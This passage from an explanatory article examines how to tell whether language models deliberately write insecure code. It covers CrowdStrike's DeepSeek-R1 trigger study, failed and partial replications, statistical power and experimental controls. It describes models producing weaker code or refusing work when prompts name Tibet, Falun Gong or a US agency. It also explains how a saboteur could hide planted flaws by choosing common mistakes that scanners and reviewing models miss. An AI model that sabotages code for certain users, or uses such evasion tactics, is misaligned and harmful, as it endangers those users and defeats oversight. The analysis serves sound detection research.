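However, that calculation assumes we chose the program before knowing it had a flaw. If a reviewer searches 100 programs from an honest model for a mistake the model makes 1% of the time, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Knowing only that the search found something would raise a 1% suspicion of sabotage to 1.6%, not 48%. The number of flaws is much more informative, since a sabotaged model would have made the mistake in about 90 of the programs. A reviewer who looks for anything strange is even more likely to find something by chance.

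Models often write defences that don't work, so a function that appears to check a password but accepts any password may not be deliberate concealment, even though it seems suspicious. The assistant in Perry and colleagues' study often suggested an ineffective folder check, and someone who saw only that check might think it was meant to hide a weakness.

A skilled saboteur can also avoid obvious signs of concealment. The Underhanded C Contest, which ran in most years between 2005 and 2015, challenged programmers to write code that did something malicious, such as miscounting votes, but looked innocent to other programmers. The best entries looked like honest mistakes even to someone who had found the problem.

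A third sign is that the flaw helps only someone who already knows about it. Any attacker can exploit SQL injection, but a secret login mainly helps whoever has the password. A secret login can still be innocent, like the fixed-password one that an agent added to one of Deng and colleagues' websites, or the hidden ones that programmers add for maintenance.

A connection to something outside the program would be harder to explain as an accident. If the code sends customers' data to an unfamiliar server, investigators can try to find out who controls it. A model might make up a server address, but it is unlikely to make up one that belongs to someone with a reason to want the data. Finding such an owner is persuasive evidence because it connects the flaw to a person, which the code alone rarely does.

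### Why a saboteur might choose a common flaw

A saboteur who wants to avoid blame has good reason to choose common mistakes. If a reviewer finds an SQL command built by joining text strings, the model's developer can point to many other models that write the same thing. If models that haven't been sabotaged make this mistake 40% of the time, one example would raise a 1% suspicion of sabotage to only about 2.5%, even if a sabotaged model made it every time. A reviewer who finds a rare, elaborate backdoor is much less likely to believe it was an accident.

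A saboteur who uses a common flaw probably runs a greater risk that a scanner will find it, because scanner makers write rules for familiar mistakes first. Other attackers may also find the flaw and use it, which could lead someone to repair it. There seem to be no published detection rates that compare common flaws with rare ones, so it is hard to say how much these risks deter a saboteur.

Scanners still miss many common flaws. Semgrep missed 46% of the vulnerable programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's experiment, which tested well-known weakness classes. Missing authorisation checks would suit a saboteur especially well, because they are common enough to pass as accidents and static analysers rarely detect them.

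A language model that reviews code may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the share of the writer's flaws that the reviewer misses by the share it misses from an independent source. If those shares are 60% and 30%, the ratio is 2, which suggests that the two models tend to have the same blind spots. If both models were trained on the same poisoned data, the reviewer might have learned to ignore the planted flaw.

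Scanning helps protect users from both accidental and deliberate flaws, but it doesn't necessarily make the remaining flaws stronger evidence of sabotage. Suppose a scanner catches half of all flaws of a certain kind, accidental or deliberate, and programmers fix them. The flaw then remains in 20% of programs from honest models, down from 40%, and in 45% of programs from sabotaged models, down from 90%. Because both rates have fallen by half, finding the flaw still raises a 1% estimated chance of sabotage to only about 2%. The flaw would become stronger evidence only if honest models made the mistake less often while sabotaged models continued to make it, or if the scanner were better at catching accidental flaws than deliberate ones.

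## Testing whether a trigger makes a model's code less secure

To test whether a particular word makes a model's code less secure, researchers give the model the same tasks with and without that word. They count the vulnerable programs in each group and calculate whether chance could explain the difference. The test needs a large number of programs because one flawed program is weak evidence of sabotage. In the best-known test, from November 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when the prompt mentioned Tibet.

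Chance matters because a model's answers vary. Two groups of answers to identical prompts will rarely have exactly the same vulnerability rate, so researchers compare the gap with the gaps that luck typically produces:

z = (rate with trigger − rate without trigger) / standard error

The standard error is roughly the size of the gap that chance alone typically produces, and it shrinks as the number of answers grows. If the trigger has no effect, z will be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the trigger has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

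### CrowdStrike's experiment with DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment with 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", usually followed by a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike, an American security company, tried 121 wordings, including one with no added phrase, and collected five answers to each task with each wording, or 30,250 answers per model. It ran the full downloadable model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

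A language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the language model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. The company also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but it does not give those rates or describe its statistical tests.

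DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Before some of these refusals, it wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur community. One of the resulting sites stored passwords properly but never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the site had severe flaws. The flaws were much milder when CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website instead, but it published no counts for this comparison.

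CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, the side effect of narrow training described earlier, as a possible cause. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things and to behave worse when a prompt mentions those groups.

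### How strong the Tibet result is

Fifty tasks with five answers each make 250 answers per wording, and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68, so this is probably the right denominator. If all the answers are independent, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points:

z = 8.2 / 3.8 = 2.2

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, which would be significant if CrowdStrike had planned only this comparison. But it could compare 120 wordings with the baseline. Even if none of them had any effect, you would expect about six to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. That lowers it to 0.05 / 120, or about 0.0004, far below the Tibet result's 0.03.

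The full data could still contain much stronger evidence. CrowdStrike's list of 121 phrases fits a design that combines each of 12 general settings with each of nine places or groups (both lists include "none") and adds 13 named organisations (12 × 9 + 13 = 121). If so, pooling across settings would give 3,000 answers that mention Tibet and 3,000 that mention no place or group. With samples that large, even a rise from 19% to 23% would give a z of about 3.8, and there would be eight comparisons to correct for instead of 120. CrowdStrike's statement that Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong had significant effects may come from a pooled comparison like this.

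Pairing the answers by task could also help. The 250 answers are not fully independent, because some tasks almost always produce a flaw and others almost never do. Suppose five tasks always produce a flaw, 35 never do, and the other ten are in between. Suppose also that in those ten, 22 of 50 answers are vulnerable without the trigger and 43 of 50 with it. The totals would then be 47 and 68 out of 250, matching CrowdStrike's rates. But a comparison within the ten variable tasks would give a z of 4.4, which remains significant after the correction.

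These task results are invented, and real results could make the evidence weaker or stronger. A paired result would also apply mainly to the tasks tested. Ten tasks that respond to the trigger are closer to ten observations than to a hundred if the conclusion is about programming in general.

### How many answers a test needs

A common aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. For a single planned comparison, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately:

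n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the vulnerability rates without and with the trigger. The factor 7.85 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold and 80% power. Correcting for 120 comparisons raises it to about 19.1.

| Rate without trigger | Rate with trigger | Answers per group, one comparison | Answers per group, 120 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | About 110 | About 270 |
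| 19% | 27.2% | About 410 | About 1,000 |
| 50% | 58.2% | About 580 | About 1,400 |

A high baseline rate therefore makes a trigger harder to find, because each flaw is less suspicious and researchers need several times as many answers to detect the same rise. With 250 answers per wording, a real gap like the one CrowdStrike found would reach p < 0.05 only about 59% of the time, and about 9% of the time after the correction.

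### Selective reporting and the September figures

Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results" in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter on the legal site Lawfare. The company had published a vulnerability rate for a control system in Tibet but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings, and Uren assumed that the unpublished rates were less dramatic.

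Picking the wording with the highest measured rate can make it seem to have an effect when it has none. If the true rate were 19% for all 120 wordings, the highest measured rate would typically be around 25% by chance. The usual remedy is to find a promising wording in one set of answers and then test only that wording on a fresh set.

Figures that CrowdStrike had given the *Washington Post* two months earlier provide some of the missing data. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8% of programs for industrial control systems had flaws when the request named no group. So asking for an industrial control system may by itself account for nearly half of the rise from 19% to 27.2%. If both figures come from the same set of answers, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 points (z = 1.1, p = 0.26), which could easily be chance.

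The rate was 42.1% when the control system was for the Islamic State. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, which quotes the newspaper at length, adds that DeepSeek refused 61% of requests for that group. If it refused the same share of these requests, about 98 answers remained, and the 19-point gap has a z-score of about 3.6. This is the only published rate that would pass the strict correction, but the Islamic State is a terrorist group that Western models also refuse to help, so the worse code may reflect something other than Chinese politics.

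Refusals also complicate the comparison. The tasks DeepSeek agreed to do for the Islamic State or Falun Gong may differ from the ones it refused, and could be harder. The Tibet result doesn't have this problem, since DeepSeek reportedly did not refuse work for any region.

### A failed attempt to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, reports four experiments. The first used 20 tasks, with five answers each, for two of the suspected triggers and a control. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, as in CrowdStrike's study. The second experiment replaced the score with a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw, such as SQL injection. The third tested whether the triggers made the model worse at programming in general. The fourth used static analysis on 282 samples from CyberSecEval. None of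 the four experiments found a noticeable difference.

These experiments were too small to rule out an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported. With 100 answers per group, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant only about 28% of the time. In the fourth experiment, it would be significant about 64% of the time, assuming 282 answers per wording.

The baselines were also very different, at 19% and 85% for the same model, which suggests that the tasks or the scoring differed a great deal. The judge rated 85% of the replication's answers vulnerable even without a trigger, and a commenter who read them agreed that they were very insecure. A 43% increase from 85% was impossible because it would take the rate above 100%. gersonkroiz warned that the failure to replicate might come from details CrowdStrike had not published, or from the replicators' lack of security expertise.

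### Tests of newer models

The consulting firm and defence contractor Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) reports how an overall vulnerability score changed when the prompt mentioned a US government agency:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
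| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

This is at most a partial replication. The headline trigger is the US government instead of Tibet or Falun Gong, and the newer DeepSeek model hardly reacted to it. According to the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs received a vulnerability score, mainly because of refusals. With five models and 27 wordings, that averages fewer than eight scored answers per combination, spread over several tasks. The firm says it repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it gives no p-values or margins of error. The 5% and 20% changes could well be noise, and the 130% change is hard to judge.

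The published charts compare prompts that name the US agency with prompts that name no customer. Software for any government might be more elaborate and so have more flaws. Booz Allen's prompts also included a Chinese government agency, which would have been the natural comparison.

Outside experts disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, quoted by Fox News, thought there wasn't enough evidence for claims about cause or about Chinese models in general. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference was probably small in practice. Booz Allen used the models through online services, which may add their own filters or instructions.

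In October 2026 Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of Chinese models, ran real attacks against applications written by a smaller Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes one BaxBench task, a web service that stores users' secrets. The model built the service 190 times for each customer. Attacks were 19% more likely to succeed against applications for "a US defense contractor" than against those for "a Chinese defense contractor". A flaw that exposed all the stored secrets to anyone with an account was 28% more common when the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group.

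The choice of two defence contractors is a clear improvement, because the prompts differ only in nationality. But the strength of a 19% relative increase depends on the rate it starts from:

| Chinese contractor | US contractor | z with 190 applications each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% hackable | 23.8% hackable | 0.9 |
| 40% hackable | 47.6% hackable | 1.5 |
| 60% hackable | 71.4% hackable | 2.3 |

Even without correcting for the other comparisons, only the last of these would be significant. A single task also can't show whether the effect extends to other programs.

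*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), the closest test of Western models, gave GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 descriptions of different users and found no systematic pattern in security flaws. For GPT-OSS-120B, Bandit raised between 34 and 71 warnings per persona and 48 for the neutral prompt, nearly all of low severity. If each persona had the same number of answers, the worst persona's warning rate was 48% higher than the neutral prompt's. This is about the same relative increase as in CrowdStrike's headline result, but here the researchers treated it as ordinary variation.

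No official body seems to have tested whether the customer's identity changes code security. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a newer Chinese model's capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse. In another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found a lot of political censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English. This suggests that researchers should test triggers in both languages, since a test in English could miss an effect that appears only in Chinese.

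### Controls that separate the explanations

A proven difference between two prompts could still have several causes. The extra words might distract the model, whatever they mean. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), a study of AI-written browser extensions, found that more detailed descriptions made most models' code less secure. A good test needs neutral phrases as long and as unusual as the suspected trigger, such as "run by a medieval music society". Booz Allen included four neutral customers, including a local restaurant and a football fan club, but none is as unusual in a coding prompt as Falun Gong.

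*A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a study of how surrounding code affects security, uses a similar control. It adds security code from an unrelated project to some prompts as a placebo, to separate the effect of useful information from the effect of a longer prompt. Another control adds only a general security reminder.

The judge also needs a control, because the trigger itself can affect its verdicts and create a false gap. Errors that are equally common in both groups only make a gap look smaller. If the word "Tibet" in a page title led the judge to wrongly flag an extra 10% of the clean programs, this alone would produce a gap of eight points, since 81% of programs were clean. Researchers can prevent this by replacing names in the code before judging it, or by testing the code with real attacks, as Hirundo did.

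Another useful comparison is with the same model before its later training:

| Explanation | Equally unusual neutral words | Model before post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger planted in post-training | No change | No effect |
| Side effect of political post-training | No change | No effect |
| Poorer training data about some places | No change | Effect already present |
| Distraction | Code gets worse | Effect probably present |

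The *Washington Post*'s story includes the third explanation, which is that public code connected with Tibet might be less secure than code for American customers, and a model could learn the difference in pretraining. A saboteur could also plant a trigger in the pretraining data, and the results in this table would look the same.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, made by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers. This model often had even stronger biases than R1. If the original Llama doesn't have these biases, they probably came from R1's answers. CrowdStrike tested a Western model of the same size, but did not name it or publish how often it wrote insecure code when prompts included triggers.

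Hirundo instead removed the political training from Qwen3-Coder's weights. Luria reports that all three gaps it had found then disappeared, including one that had remained when the prompt asked for secure code. This is the best evidence so far that political training causes the effect, but it comes from the company that sells the remedy. A gap can also disappear by chance, and confirming that it is gone takes about twice as many answers per group as showing that it existed. A further control would be to make an unrelated change of similar size to the model and check whether that also removes the gap.

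The kind of flaw also helps distinguish sabotage from distraction. Sabotage would produce working code with a serious hidden flaw, whereas distraction should produce more mistakes of every kind. In CrowdStrike's example of a payment program for a bank in Tibet, the model wrote passwords into the code, but the program was also invalid PHP and would not have run, which looks more like a general decline. However, gersonkroiz found no decline in DeepSeek-R1's general programming ability when the triggers were present. Researchers could settle this by reporting the share of working programs and the distribution of severity scores for each wording.

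Reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, can suggest why a trigger makes its code less secure. Booz Allen's webinar *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* described traces in which a model spent 70 to 150 lines debating what Chinese policy allowed before it wrote ordinary code for a US agency. The firm's researchers thought this debate made the code worse. In another case, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work and then did the task anyway, with six imports of code that did not exist. These are selected examples, and a count of such debates in secure and insecure answers would be more convincing. Traces also don't reliably predict what a model will do. For example, DeepSeek-R1 planned a program for Falun Gong and then refused to write it.

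### From an effect to an intention

Some readers inferred a motive from CrowdStrike's result. The think tank FDD (2025) described the study as evidence of the combined threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese models. US congressman Darin LaHood said it showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. CrowdStrike had called deliberate training unlikely, and Booz Allen likewise says it has no proof of intent and saw no backdoors, though it recommends banning the models from government work.

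More answers would make us surer that the wording matters, but they would not help us tell whether the cause is a planted trigger or a side effect of political training. The two explanations have identical rows in the table above, so a result that fits one also fits the other.

Western models also react to names, though few people suspect sabotage in their case. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code for a US agency than for an unnamed customer, perhaps because it associates government work with strict standards. Someone who used the US agency as the baseline could describe the same result as less secure code for everyone else. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), GPT-5 rated policies at 82 out of 100 on average when the United States endorsed them and at 70 when China did. That test didn't involve code, but it shows that a country's name can shift a model's output even when nobody has planted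 a trigger.

Some details of the DeepSeek results fit sabotage poorly. A refusal alerts the user, so a saboteur who wanted Falun Gong to run insecure software would hardly want the model to refuse 45% of the group's requests. The effect is also weaker than in the models that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained, which wrote vulnerable code up to five times as often with the trigger. For the control system in Tibet, DeepSeek did so 1.4 times as often. But a careful saboteur might choose a small effect to avoid detection. The refusals might also be unplanned, since they could come from separate training. Fox News reports that Heim considered planted triggers technically possible but found it implausible that the Chinese developers had planted these.

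Stronger evidence of intent would have to come from the training process, such as training examples that pair a group's name with deliberately flawed code, or instructions to staff to create such examples. DeepSeek has published the model's weights, so outsiders can measure its behaviour as often as they like, but the weights don't include the training data or the reasons for choosing it.
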